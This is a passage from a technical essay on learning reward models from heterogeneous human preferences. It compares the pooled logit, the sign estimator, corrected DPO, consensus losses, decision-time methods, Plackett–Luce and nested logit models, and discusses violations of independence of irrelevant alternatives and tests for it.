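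The weakness of this approach is that it favours tastes that explain many choices. A dislike shared by 1% of annotators affects at most 1% of the data, and much less if few prompts involve it. In PRISM, 1% of annotators is 15 people with about 20 comparisons each. A low-rank model would probably leave out their dislike, even if it were intense enough to change the average utility.

Information about annotators can help fit the distribution of their tastes. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (Chen, Fuh and Tsai, 2026) combines named product attributes with low-rank factors in a study of an online wine shop, and penalises large coefficients. Its model recommended wines better than a popularity ranking did, especially wines a customer had not bought before. The same combination would suit reward models, with named features such as length and tone covering the tastes the developer expects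 and learned factors covering the rest.

An annotator's answers to background questions can also help predict their position on the factors. With $m$ answers and five factors, this adds only $5m$ parameters, and it gives a better initial estimate of a new annotator's tastes than the population average. Fiebig and colleagues describe a study by Harris and Keane that roughly doubled a standard measure of fit by asking consumers directly how much they valued each attribute. Questions like "Do you prefer short answers?" are likely to be more useful than questions about age or occupation. Background answers also help if annotators differ from the eventual users, because the developer can reweight the fitted tastes to match the users' answers.

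A developer who wants average utility needs only the mean taste $b$ from the fitted distribution. Rewards are linear in tastes, so the average reward of a response is $b \cdot \phi(x, y)$, and misspecifying the rest of the distribution matters only because it can distort $b$. With separate types, Shirali and colleagues suggest averaging the types' rewards, using the average to relabel a preference dataset, and training the policy on the new labels with DPO. This requires training and storing a model for each type. It may also be more work than estimating average utility requires, since Aouad and colleagues report that their sign estimator compares favourably with methods that model each person's tastes.

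## Estimating the average without modelling the distribution

Some methods aim at average utility directly, without estimating the distribution of tastes. Each needs either a different assumption or extra data instead.

### Predicting the winner instead of the win rate

In 1975 the econometrician Charles Manski proposed fitting choice models without specifying how the random terms are distributed. For two options, Manski's maximum score estimator picks the coefficients that correctly predict the largest number of choices:

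$$\hat\beta = \arg\max_{\|\beta\|=1} \sum_i z_i\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta \cdot X_i),$$

where $X_i$ is the difference in features and $z_i$ is +1 if the person chose the first option and −1 otherwise. The length of $\beta$ is fixed because multiplying every coefficient by the same positive number changes no prediction.

The estimator assumes that the difference between the two random terms has a median of zero for every $X$. Komarova (2026), in *Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice*, explains why this is enough. A difference with median zero is as likely to favour one option as the other, so the option with the higher systematic utility is chosen more than half the time. How much more depends on the distribution, but the estimator doesn't use this. The spread of the random terms can also vary with $X$ in any way.

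This flexibility is useful when annotators have different tastes, because their disagreement about a feature acts like extra noise on pairs that differ in that feature. The pooled logit is misspecified when noise varies across pairs in this way, but maximum score allows the variation as long as the median of the noise stays at zero.

The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues brings the same idea to reward models. It replaces the cross-entropy loss with the 0–1 loss, which counts wrongly predicted comparisons. It assumes that people's utility gaps are symmetric around the average gap $\bar\Delta$, so that a gap lying $e$ above the average is as common as one lying $e$ below it. The share of people who choose the first response is then

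$$g(\bar\Delta) = \mathbb{E}_e\big[\sigma(\bar\Delta + e)\big].$$

When $\bar\Delta = 0$, $\sigma(e)$ and $\sigma(-e)$ are equally likely for every $e$ and add up to one, so the share is half. Raising $\bar\Delta$ raises every term, so the first response wins a majority exactly when its average utility is higher.

In an earlier example with symmetric tastes, everyone has coefficient 1 on accuracy, while half have 3 on length and half have −1. Suppose response A is more accurate by 0.8 and B is longer by 1. B's average utility is higher by 0.2, and B wins 52.1% of comparisons. The pooled logit gives length only about half the weight of accuracy, so it scores A higher. The sign estimator would weight the two features equally and choose B. Under symmetry, the sign estimator's ranking also doesn't depend on how often each response appears in the data, unlike the pooled logit's.

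### When the majority misleads

The symmetry assumption holds for mixed logits with normally distributed tastes, whatever their covariance, but not in the example where two jokes are worth +1 to 70% of people and −4 to the rest. The jokes have an average utility of −0.5 but win 51.7% of comparisons, so the sign estimator wrongly favours them, as the pooled model does.

Symmetry must also hold for the gap between two responses, but Aouad and colleagues state it only for each response separately. Suppose three equal groups give responses A, B and C utilities of (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2). The utilities of each response are symmetric around 1, but the gaps between A and B are 1, −2 and 1, which are not symmetric. If everyone then values B by 0.05 more, B has the higher average utility, yet A still wins 51.9% of comparisons. When utility is a weighted sum of features, Aouad and colleagues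 instead assume that the whole set of tastes is symmetric, which rules this case out.

Inattention can move the threshold away from one half. Suppose that in 10% of comparisons annotators read only the longer response and choose it. If they are evenly split when they read both, the longer response wins 55% of the time. A developer should conclude that a longer response is better only if it wins more than 55%, and an estimator that uses 50% as the threshold will favour longer responses. Komarova shows that limited attention can produce such thresholds even when the random terms favour neither option. Randomising which response appears on the left would cancel a habit of picking the left one, but it would not remove the bias towards length.

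The method also works best with pairs. For example, suppose half of annotators value a long answer at 2, a medium one at 0 and a short one at −2, and the other half have the opposite tastes. All three answers have the same average utility, and annotators split 50/50 on every pair. But when annotators pick the best of all three, the long and short answers each get 44% of choices and the medium one gets 12%. If a developer turned these choices into pairs by recording that the winner beat each of the others, the long answer would appear to beat the medium one 79% of the time. Manski's 1975 result covered choices among several options, but it assumed that the random terms have the same distribution for every option, and here tastes vary for the long and short answers but not for the medium one.

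### Fitting the sign estimator

The 0–1 loss is flat except where a prediction changes, so its gradient can't guide the search for a minimum, and finding the exact minimum is computationally hard in general. Aouad and colleagues replace $\mathrm{sign}(t)$ with the smooth curve $2\sigma(\lambda t) - 1$, which approaches a step as $\lambda$ grows, and change $\lambda$ gradually during training. Joel Horowitz proposed a smoothed version of maximum score in 1992.

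Machine learning researchers usually replace the 0–1 loss with a convex one, such as the logistic loss. Using the logistic loss here would bring back the pooled estimator, since it is the same as the cross-entropy loss. With the smoothed loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction levels off as the model's confidence grows, whereas the cross-entropy penalty keeps growing. However, training with the smoothed loss may stop at a local minimum.

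Doubling every reward leaves the 0–1 loss unchanged, so the estimator can't recover the overall size of the rewards. With a linear reward, it can still recover the ratios between coefficients, and the developer can set the overall size by retuning the penalty $\tau$. Recovering the ratios requires pairs whose features differ by small amounts in every direction. If each response has its own unconstrained reward, the estimator recovers only a ranking. As Aouad and colleagues acknowledge, many sets of rewards share a ranking but lead to different policies.

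The estimator learns slowly, because most of the information comes from close pairs. Suppose the estimated coefficients point in a direction that is off by a small angle $\alpha$. They predict the wrong winner only when the average utility gap is near zero, which happens in a share of pairs roughly proportional to $\alpha$. In those pairs the majority is also narrow, by a margin roughly proportional to $\alpha$, so the mistake costs only about $\alpha^2$ in correct predictions. With $n$ comparisons, the sampling noise from the same few pairs is about $\sqrt{\alpha/n}$. The data can't reveal the mistake once

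$$\alpha^2 \approx \sqrt{\alpha/n}, \quad\text{or}\quad \alpha \approx n^{-1/3}.$$

Halving the angle therefore takes eight times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many for an ordinary logit. Kim and Pollard established this cube-root rate for the maximum score estimator in 1990. Aouad and colleagues prove a finite-sample error bound that grows with roughly the cube root of the number of features, apart from constants that also depend on that number. Methods that estimate the whole distribution of tastes without assuming its shape have much worse guarantees when there are many features.

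### A test on 200 simulated people

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on "digital twins", which are descriptions of real Americans based on their answers to about 500 survey questions. For each of 200 twins, they asked the language model GPT-4o-mini how likely that person would be to prefer one response to another, using 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They then fitted a linear utility to each twin's probabilities, using 2,880 features from the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. They treated these 200 fitted utilities as the true utilities and drew choices from them.

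With 200,000 comparisons, the pooled model's coefficients were 63° away from the true average taste and the sign estimator's were 41° away. The pooled model's fitted reward preferred the wrong response in about 13% of pairs, compared with under 8% for the sign estimator's. An angle of 41° is still large, but many directions in the space of 2,880 features probably make little difference to which of two real responses is better. When the researchers multiplied the variance of tastes by twelve, the error rate rose from 11.6% to 18.2% for the pooled model and from 8.2% to 11.2% for the sign estimator.

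Aouad and colleagues also compared the sign estimator with the EM algorithm. With two classes, EM did better than the pooled model, but with three or five it did worse than with two. The sign estimator beat all three versions without using annotators' identities. They suggest that splitting the sample made EM's estimates noisier, or that EM stopped at poor solutions. The test was hard for EM because each simulated annotator made only five choices and each class needed 2,880 coefficients. A model with a few named features and twenty choices per person would be a stronger comparison.

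The personas did not have to satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the result suggests that the estimator tolerates some asymmetry. It can't show how asymmetric real annotators' tastes are. GPT-4o-mini's guesses about people may well vary less than the people do, and two random personas' probabilities for the same pair differed by only 10 percentage points on average. An intense dislike shared by a small group could easily be missing from the simulated data. The simulated choices came from a logit with the same noise for everyone, so they contained no fatigue or half-read responses. A run in which everyone had the average taste would show how much of the 63° comes from pooling different people and how much from having many features and limited data.

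### Correcting DPO with two choices from one person

Shirali and colleagues correct DPO by adjusting its predicted win rates for how much people differ. Let $h$ be the reward gap implied by the policy and $V$ the variance of people's gaps for that pair. Ordinary DPO predicts a win rate of $\sigma(h)$, and the corrected version predicts

$$\sigma(h) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\sigma''(h)\,V,$$

where $\alpha$ now sets the strength of the correction. The curvature $\sigma''$ is negative for positive gaps and positive for negative ones, so the extra term moves the predicted win rate towards one half. The fitted gap then has to be larger to match the same data.

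To estimate $V$, Shirali and colleagues train a second model on pairs of comparisons by the same annotator. It predicts the joint probability of the annotator's two choices. Entering the same comparison twice, with the same response chosen each time, gives the average squared choice probability, which is used to calculate the variance. Annotators don't have to judge any comparison twice, but the model has to extrapolate to repeated comparisons, which it has never seen.

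Even for moderate gaps, the correction is only approximate. In the earlier example with a single joke, worth +0.5 to 70% of people and −2 to the rest, the average gap is −0.25. Ordinary DPO estimates it at −0.11. The theoretical value, $\alpha = 1$, gives −0.15. Doubling $\alpha$ gives −0.20, and tripling it overshoots to −0.34.

Shirali and colleagues also found that stronger corrections worked better in a small simulation with 40 prompts, 40 responses and three groups of users. Ordinary DPO favoured the responses in the middle, although average reward was highest on either side. With $\alpha = 1$ the corrected policy favoured the higher-reward responses, and larger values brought it closer to the best policy. But a developer with real annotators doesn't know the best policy, so they have no such target for tuning $\alpha$.

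### Learning from unanimous panels

Shirali and colleagues also propose a method that recovers average utility exactly, even for the lopsided tastes in the joke example. It needs one annotator of each type to judge every pair. Suppose there are $m$ equally common types, and type $u$ has a gap of $\Delta_u$ between responses A and B. If the annotators choose independently according to the logit model, then

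$$\frac{\Pr(\text{all choose A})}{\Pr(\text{all choose B})} = \prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = \prod_u e^{\Delta_u} = e^{m\bar\Delta}.$$

Among pairs with a unanimous verdict, A therefore wins with probability $\sigma(m\bar\Delta)$. The developer can discard every pair with a split vote, multiply the reward gap by $m$, and minimise the usual loss. The method works because $\sigma(\Delta)/\sigma(-\Delta) = e^\Delta$, so a strong preference contributes its full reward gap rather than a probability near 0 or 1.

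For the two jokes, a panel of ten would have seven people at +1 and three at −4. The odds that a unanimous panel prefers the jokes are $e^{7-12} = e^{-5}$, and dividing the log odds by ten gives the correct average of −0.5. But such a panel agrees only about once in 10,300 attempts, so each usable verdict requires over 100,000 judgements.

The result depends on who is on the panel. If the developer draws ten new people at random for each pair, the chance that all ten choose the jokes is $0.517^{10}$. The odds among unanimous panels are then $(0.517/0.483)^{10}$, so the estimate is again the pooled +0.07. A developer who doesn't know the types could ask the same few people to judge everything and treat each person as a type. That would recover the average utility of those people, who might not represent anyone else.

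The derivation also depends on the exact shape of the logistic curve. If annotators in the joke example pressed the wrong button 2% of the time, the estimate would shrink from −0.5 to −0.31, because accidental votes for the jokes would make the 30% who dislike them appear to dislike them less strongly.

Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no consistent direct loss can use disagreements between annotators. Their theorem covers losses that depend on a pair only through the policy and the starting model, and that lead to the best policy for every possible set of preferences. For example, if two of four types have extreme and opposite preferences that cancel out, nearly every vote is split, and the average depends on the other two types. The proof shows that a loss can have its minimum at the right average for every combination of their preferences only if split votes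 have no effect on training. Fitting a separate reward for each type and averaging the rewards avoids this limit because that method isn't direct.

Shirali and colleagues tested the consensus loss on Llama-3-8B with 160,800 training pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They replaced the original labels with choices by three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. The table shows how often each trained model agreed with the true average reward on 17,104 test pairs, averaged over five runs.

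| | Pooled labels | Unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| Policy trained directly | 67.4% | 71.7% |

Unanimous labels did better in every run, by 1.9 to 6.6 points for reward models and by 1.0 to 8.7 points for policies, but they also used more annotation. For each pair, the researchers redrew the three types' choices until all three agreed, while the pooled method got one choice from one random type. Agreement would take twelve choices on average if all three types were indifferent, and about 29 with gaps of 2, −2 and 0. Real annotators would also remember their answers, so a developer couldn't keep asking until they agreed. A fairer comparison would give the pooled method a dozen choices per pair.

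### What decision times add

Echenique and colleagues need only one anonymous choice per person, provided the developer also records how long it took. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it is strong enough to decide. The evidence starts at zero and moves at an average speed $v$, which is the person's utility gap between the two responses. The person picks the first response if the evidence reaches $b$ before $-b$, and the second otherwise. The probability of picking the first is $\sigma(2bv)$, so the choices alone follow the usual logit.

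Decision times distinguish a population that disagrees about jokes from one in which everyone values them at +0.07, even when the choices are anonymous. With $b = 0.5$, the joke example has its usual choice probabilities. The 30% who dislike jokes take an average of 0.12 time units to decide, and the 70% who like them take 0.23. Choices of the plain answer are therefore about 29% faster on average than choices of the jokes. If everyone valued the jokes at +0.07, the two kinds of choice would take equally long on average, because in this model a person's decision time doesn't depend on which response they choose.

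To estimate the average gap, Echenique and colleagues code each choice as $z = +1$ or $-1$, multiply it by a weight that depends on the time $t$, and average the results. The weight is

$$w_b(t) = \frac{\sum_{k \ge 0}\left(c_k^2/t - 1\right)e^{-c_k^2/2t}}{\sum_{k \ge 0}(-1)^k c_k\, e^{-c_k^2/2t}}, \qquad c_k = (2k+1)b.$$

For quick decisions the weight $w_b(t)$ is close to $b/t - 1/b$, where the first term is a speed, the distance to the boundary divided by the time taken. For slow decisions the weight falls towards zero. For a person with gap $v$, the average of $z$ is $\tanh(bv)$, so the weight has to average $v/\tanh(bv)$ for $z\,w_b(t)$ to average $v$. The weight $w_b(t)$ is the only smooth function of time that does so for every $v$. When utility depends on features, an ordinary linear regression of $z\,w_b(t)$ on the feature differences estimates the average taste.

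The boundary $b$ is unknown, but the fastest decisions reveal it, since very fast ones are rarer when the boundary is far away. If $\hat L(\lambda)$ is the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$ over all decisions, the estimate is

$$\tilde b = \frac{\log \hat L(\lambda) - \log \hat L(4\lambda)}{\sqrt{2\lambda}},$$

with $\lambda$ growing slowly as the sample grows. Using two values of $\lambda$ removes most of the bias that a single value would leave.

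This assumes that all annotators have the same boundary, meaning they are equally cautious. Echenique and colleagues show that if they aren't, a simpler estimate based on a single value of $\lambda$ approaches the lowest boundary in the population, however few people have it. A small group of hasty annotators could then determine the estimated boundary for everyone, and more careful people would look slow and get too little weight. A developer can estimate separate boundaries for groups it can observe, such as users of different interfaces. Differences in thinking speed cause a related problem, because someone who thinks twice as fast looks exactly like someone with a lower boundary and preferences about 41% stronger.

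Reading time is probably the biggest obstacle to using this method for annotation. The model describes only the time taken to decide, but annotators comparing two long answers spend most of their time reading. Echenique and colleagues extend their method to a fixed delay before each decision, using three values of $\lambda$ to estimate it. They leave random delays for future work. For longer responses, they suggest adding a feature to the utility gap to account for reading difficulty. This seems unlikely to be enough, because reading delays the start of a decision, whereas that feature changes how fast the evidence accumulates.

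In simulations that follow the model, the error of the response-time method kept falling as data accumulated, while the pooled logit's levelled off. The real data came from 98 people who chose between a smaller reward today and a reward of 10 after a delay of up to a year. With 5,000 choices, the response-time estimate was about 4° away from the average of the participants' individual logit estimates, and the pooled logit was about 6° to 7° away. Both were close to that average, which was itself estimated from choices alone. The researchers had dropped two participants who always chose the same kind of reward, although a pooled logit gives less weight to people with very strong preferences. The task didn't require reading long text, and standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record response times, so the method hasn't been tested in the setting where developers would use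 it.

### Choosing a method

The sign estimator is the easiest to try, since it needs no new data. A developer can fit it alongside the ordinary reward model and look at the pairs on which the two disagree. There may be few such pairs, because in most of the Pew survey questions that Shirali and colleagues examined, the pooled ranking already matched the ranking by average reward. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, though, since both methods choose the jokes. Decision times would be worth recording now, because doing so takes almost no effort and nobody can recover them later, but I would not train a reward on them until someone has accounted for reading time.

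| Method | Data needed | Main assumption | What it estimates | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum score, sign estimator | anonymous choices between pairs | utility gaps are symmetric around their average | ranking by average utility; with linear rewards, the average taste up to a common factor | an intense minority, as with the jokes |
| Corrected DPO | two linked choices per annotator | people's gaps are close together | average utility, approximately | widely spread gaps |
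| Consensus loss | a choice by every type on every pair | exact logit choices and known types | average utility | many types, or panels drawn at random |
| Response times | one anonymous choice and its decision time | drift-diffusion with a shared boundary | average utility | hasty annotators and varying reading times |

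## When the other available responses change the choice

Tang and Feng (2025) point out in *Beyond Pairwise* that the annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked several responses to each prompt. An annotator's preference between any two responses may then depend on which others are shown, although the logit model assumes that it doesn't.

### Two conditions called IIA

Luce's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is about choice probabilities. It states that for any two options A and B, and any two sets $S$ and $T$ that contain both,

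$$\frac{\Pr(A \mid S)}{\Pr(B \mid S)} = \frac{\Pr(A \mid T)}{\Pr(B \mid T)}.$$

The logit model satisfies Luce's condition because the ratio of the probabilities of choosing A and B is always $e^{V_A - V_B}$, which doesn't involve any other option. The condition describes how people choose, so data can refute it.

The economist Kenneth Arrow used the same name for a condition on rules that combine many people's rankings into a group ranking. It requires the group's order of A and B to depend only on how each person orders those two. The condition is a standard for judging rules, so data on annotators' choices could not refute it. The Borda count violates it, while majority voting on each pair satisfies it but can produce a cycle.

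A pooled reward model can therefore violate the spirit of Arrow's condition even if every annotator obeys Luce's. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of annotator, who have these utilities:

| | First type | Second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Response 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Response 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the data contain only responses 1 and 2, response 2 wins 50.2% of comparisons, so the pooled reward and average utility both favour it. Neither type ranks response 3 first, but including it can change the pooled ranking of the other two. Response 1 beats it 86% of the time and response 2 only 63%, because the first type slightly prefers response 3 to response 2. When all three are equally common in the data, the Borda counts are 0.62 for response 1 and 0.55 for response 2, so the pooled reward now favours response 1. Average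 utility still favours response 2.

### A duplicate response

The standard objection to Luce's condition is an example about buses. Suppose commuters split evenly between driving and taking a red bus, and the operator then paints half the buses blue. Under Luce's condition, the odds between the car and the red bus must stay even, and the blue bus is as good as the red one, so the logit model predicts a third for each. But if commuters don't care about colour, half of them will still drive and a quarter will take each bus.

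*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a version with text. Each of three responses is a guess at a person's favourite pet, and people are equally likely to prefer dogs or cats.

| | "dog" | "cat" | "feline" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit prediction | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| People who treat "cat" and "feline" as synonyms | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The logit model gets this wrong because it gives each response its own independent random term. Adding "feline" gives cats a second draw, and the higher of two draws tends to be higher than a single one. A person who sees the two words as equivalent has only one draw for both.

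In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested this on Jev, a commercial AI model that gives each option in a list a probability. The task was classification, such as labelling a bank customer's request. They started with the correct label and its strongest wrong rival, then added a paraphrase of the wrong one. Under Luce's condition, the correct label's average probability would have fallen from 65.6% to about 49%, but it fell only to 64.0%. The paraphrase took nearly all its probability from the label it paraphrased, but it got only about a third of their combined share, rather than the half it would have got if Jev had treated them as equivalent. Developers often use language models in place of annotators, so such results are relevant to reward learning, but labelling a request is a different task from judging two answers.

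### Best-of-several choices can reverse the reward

Xu and colleagues show how duplicate responses can distort the reward a model learns. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one kind of response and 40% prefer another, and each annotator is indifferent between responses of the same kind. Given one response of each kind, annotators choose the majority's kind 60% of the time. Given two of the majority's kind and one of the minority's, they choose each of the majority's two responses 30% of the time and the minority's 40% of the time. A multinomial logit fits these shares exactly by giving the minority's kind a reward that is higher by $\log(4/3)$, or about 0.29.

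In general, the fitted reward favours the kind of response the minority prefers if annotators choose the majority's kind less often than its share of the responses listed. Suppose the starting model writes the majority's kind 80% of the time and annotators choose from sets of four responses. In sets that contain both kinds, the majority's kind makes up 66% of the responses on average but is chosen only 60% of the time, so it gets the lower reward. The error therefore becomes more likely as the starting model gets better at writing what most people want. Using pairs avoids this error because a pair with both kinds always has one of each.

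In the simulations by Xu and colleagues, larger datasets led to policies that almost exclusively wrote the kind of response the minority preferred, partly because the penalty they used for drifting from the starting model weakens relative to the reward as the dataset grows. With a fixed penalty, the policy would still move in the wrong direction, but would not necessarily produce that kind almost exclusively.

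They also trained a reward model based on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 supplied short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. After training on 800 pairs, the reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. After training on 800 sets of one short answer and three informative ones, it did worse than guessing, because the three informative answers split 70% of the choices, about 23% each, while the short one got 30%. The experiment shows how the failure works, but it used one prompt and a deliberately lopsided design, so it doesn't show how common the failure is.

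Inclusive learning can fail even when annotators compare only two responses at a time. The method aims to reflect the whole range of people's tastes, and its reward is the log of the policy's own probability of writing a response. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that has 10 equally good wordings, and 40% prefer an idea that has 100. To match the choices between pairs of wordings, the policy must write each wording of the first idea 1.5 times as often as each wording of the second. The first idea then appears in only 15/(15 + 100), or 13%, of responses. Longer messages usually have more possible wordings, so the method favours them. DPO avoids this problem with pairs because it measures each response's probability relative to the starting model's.

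A different choice model may not solve the problem with larger sets. Komarova shows that with three or more options, an analyst who doesn't know how the random terms are distributed may be unable to tell from the choice shares which option has the higher systematic utility. In the pet example, "dog" would remain the most popular single answer even if slightly more people preferred cats.

### Fitting whole rankings

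The usual model for rankings is Plackett–Luce, which *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) describes as a sequence of logit choices. The annotator picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For three responses,

$$\Pr(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{V_A}}{e^{V_A} + e^{V_B} + e^{V_C}} \cdot \frac{e^{V_B}}{e^{V_B} + e^{V_C}}.$$

With two responses, the Plackett–Luce model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. *Follow the Winners* (2026) notes that Plackett–Luce satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which makes the preferences it implies consistent from one batch of options to the next. But the model assumes this consistency, and annotators' choices may not have it.

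The 60% and 40% groups again serve as the example, and they see two responses of the kind the majority prefers and one of the kind the minority prefers. The table shows how often a model fitted to their answers predicts that a response of the first kind would beat one of the second. The correct figure is 60%.

| Data and method | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|
| Best of three, multinomial logit | 43% |
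| Full rankings, Plackett–Luce | 67% |
| Full rankings, split into pairs | 60% |

Tang and Feng warn that splitting a ranking into pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did, can distort preferences and discard information. In this example, though, it is the only method that gives the right answer, because when a response is compared with a different one, its duplicate isn't there to take votes from it. The method needs the full ranking, since recording only that the winner beat each of the others gives 43% again.

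Polarising responses cause a different problem. *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025) shows that Plackett–Luce is mathematically the same as the Cox model, which medical researchers use to analyse survival times. Plackett–Luce's assumptions rule out many of the ways a population can divide over a response. Suppose half of annotators rank a response first and half rank it last, with two interchangeable responses in the other places. Annotators then split evenly on every pair, but Plackett–Luce gives the polarising response a reward 0.25 lower than the others. It also predicts that 32% of annotators will rank that response second, although none do. If the developer fitted the model from the bottom of each ranking upwards, the polarising response's reward would be 0.25 higher than the others.

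### Duplicates in pairwise data

Comparing responses in pairs stops duplicates from splitting votes, but adding an exact copy of a response still affects the pooled ranking in the same way as sampling the original more often. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a response very similar to an existing one barely changes the rewards. They prove that the usual pooled fit, with a penalty on large rewards, doesn't have this property.

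Their remedy gives less weight to responses that resemble others in the data. It places every possible response in a space where similar texts lie close together, then takes these steps:

1. For each response in the data, find the region of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data.
2. Use that region's share of the whole space as the response's weight.
3. Multiply each comparison's contribution to the loss by the weights of its two responses.

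A duplicate response gets most of its weight from the response it copies. In an example on a square, three responses have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third gives the third and its copy a combined weight of 0.42, and lowers the other two weights only to 0.34 and 0.24.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the weighted method on the prompt "Describe Paris". They used GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of annotator, who differed in how much they wanted to read about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicate descriptions changed the highest-reward topic from romance to art under the standard method, but hardly changed the rewards under the weighted method.

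Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show how often duplicates cause problems in real data. The weights also depend on how the developer defines the space of possible responses. The researchers used a unit cube of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. Most points in such a cube probably don't correspond to any sensible text, but the results were similar with other definitions. Removing near-duplicates before annotation would be simpler and save money.

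The weighted fit still ranks responses by a version of the Borda count, so it doesn't generally recover average utility. It also might not prevent the reversal in Shirali and colleagues' example, because response 3 isn't a copy of another response.

### Differences in taste can mimic similarity

A population can violate Luce's condition even if every person in it obeys the condition. In the joke example, 70% of people are at +1 and 30% are at −4. Suppose each person chooses by a logit, and the developer sometimes adds a second answer of either kind, with the same utility as the first. The last column shows the reward that a pooled multinomial logit gives the jokes.

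| Answers on offer | Each answer with jokes | Each plain answer | Fitted reward for the jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with jokes, one plain | 51.7% | 48.3% | +0.07 |
| Two with jokes, one plain | 30.1% | 39.8% | −0.28 |
| One with jokes, two plain | 40.6% | 29.7% | +0.31 |

Each person's odds of choosing a particular answer with jokes over a plain one stay the same. But when there are two answers with jokes, people who like jokes divide their choices between them, while those who dislike jokes keep choosing the plain answer, so the sign of the pooled reward depends on which kind of answer the developer duplicated. A mixed logit with the right two types reproduces all three rows.

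### Nested logit, probit and mixed logit

The nested logit groups similar options into nests and allows the random terms within a nest to be correlated. If option $i$ is in nest $G$, the probability of choosing it is

$$\Pr(i) = \frac{e^{V_i/\lambda}}{\sum_{j \in G} e^{V_j/\lambda}} \cdot \frac{\Big(\sum_{j \in G} e^{V_j/\lambda}\Big)^{\lambda}}{\sum_{H} \Big(\sum_{j \in H} e^{V_j/\lambda}\Big)^{\lambda}},$$

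where $H$ runs over all the nests. The first factor is the chance of choosing $i$ from within its nest, and the second is the chance of choosing that nest. The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and the correlation within a nest is $1 - \lambda^2$. When $\lambda = 1$ the formula reduces to the ordinary logit. If "cat" and "feline" share a nest, their combined probability is 67% at $\lambda = 1$, 59% at $\lambda = 0.5$, and close to 50% as $\lambda$ approaches 0.

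*Beyond Softmax* (2025) places the nested logit in a family of models that McFadden introduced in 1978, and notes that the nested logit can handle dependent options because it violates IIA. The property still holds between two options in the same nest.

Under the nested logit, annotators also choose A over B with probability $\sigma(V_A - V_B)$ if the two responses are in different nests and $\sigma((V_A - V_B)/\lambda)$ if they share one. For a given utility gap, annotators should choose more consistently between similar responses because their shared random influences cancel out. With a gap of 0.5 and $\lambda = 0.5$, the better response would win 73% of the time within a nest and 62% across nests. A developer could therefore estimate $\lambda$ from ordinary pairs, provided that the reward model's features determine the utility gaps in both kinds of pair.

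The main difficulty is choosing the nests. Transport planners can put all the buses in one nest, but a reward model needs a rule that also covers responses nobody has written yet. Clustering the embeddings of responses to each prompt would be a reasonable start. Tang and Feng mention that the nested logit and probit could fit into their training framework, but they develop it only for the multinomial logit and a model based on distances between rankings.

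The probit model allows any pattern of correlation among its normally distributed random terms. For two responses whose terms have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, A wins with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{V_A - V_B}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A developer could let $\rho$ increase with the similarity of the two texts, which avoids both nests and a separate correlation for every pair of responses.

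A mixed logit lets the utilities of similar responses be correlated through annotators' tastes. Someone who likes jokes is likely to favour every answer that contains them. But each response still has its own independent random term, so adding an exact copy of an answer wrongly raises the chance that one of the two is chosen. If a joke-lover has a 73% chance of choosing the only answer with jokes, adding a copy raises the chance of choosing either one to 84%, when it should stay at 73%.

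A model could include both nests and random tastes, as Hess, Michel Bierlaire and John Polak proposed for transport research in 2005, partly to avoid mistaking one for the other. That mistake is easy to make, because a nested logit with the joke answers in one nest fits the first two rows of the joke table exactly, with $\lambda$ about 0.5. This implies a correlation of 0.75 between the random terms of the jokes, although each person's random terms are independent. The fitted utility of the jokes is still +0.07, but the true average is −0.5. So a developer can choose a model that handles added responses correctly and still train the policy to tell unwanted jokes.

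Repeated choices by the same annotator can distinguish the two explanations, because in a nested logit where everyone has the same tastes, an annotator's last choice doesn't help predict the next one.

### Tests for IIA

Jerry Hausman and McFadden proposed a test of Luce's condition in 1984. The analyst fits a logit to the full choice sets, then removes one option, along with every choice of that option, and fits the logit again. If the condition holds, the full estimates $b_F$ and the restricted estimates $b_R$ should differ only by chance. With $C_F$ and $C_R$ as their estimated covariance matrices, the test statistic is

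$$(b_R - b_F)'\,(C_R - C_F)^{-1}\,(b_R - b_F),$$

which the analyst compares with a chi-squared distribution. In a finite sample, the difference between the two matrices may not be a valid covariance matrix, and the statistic can even be negative. Kenneth Small and Cheng Hsiao's test from 1985 compares likelihoods instead. However, it begins by splitting the sample at random, so two analysts with the same data can reach different conclusions.

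Both tests have done badly in simulations. In 2007 Simon Cheng and J. Scott Long found that the tests could reject a true null hypothesis at a rate far from the intended one, depending on the distribution of the explanatory variables. They concluded that tests of this kind are unsatisfactory for applied work.

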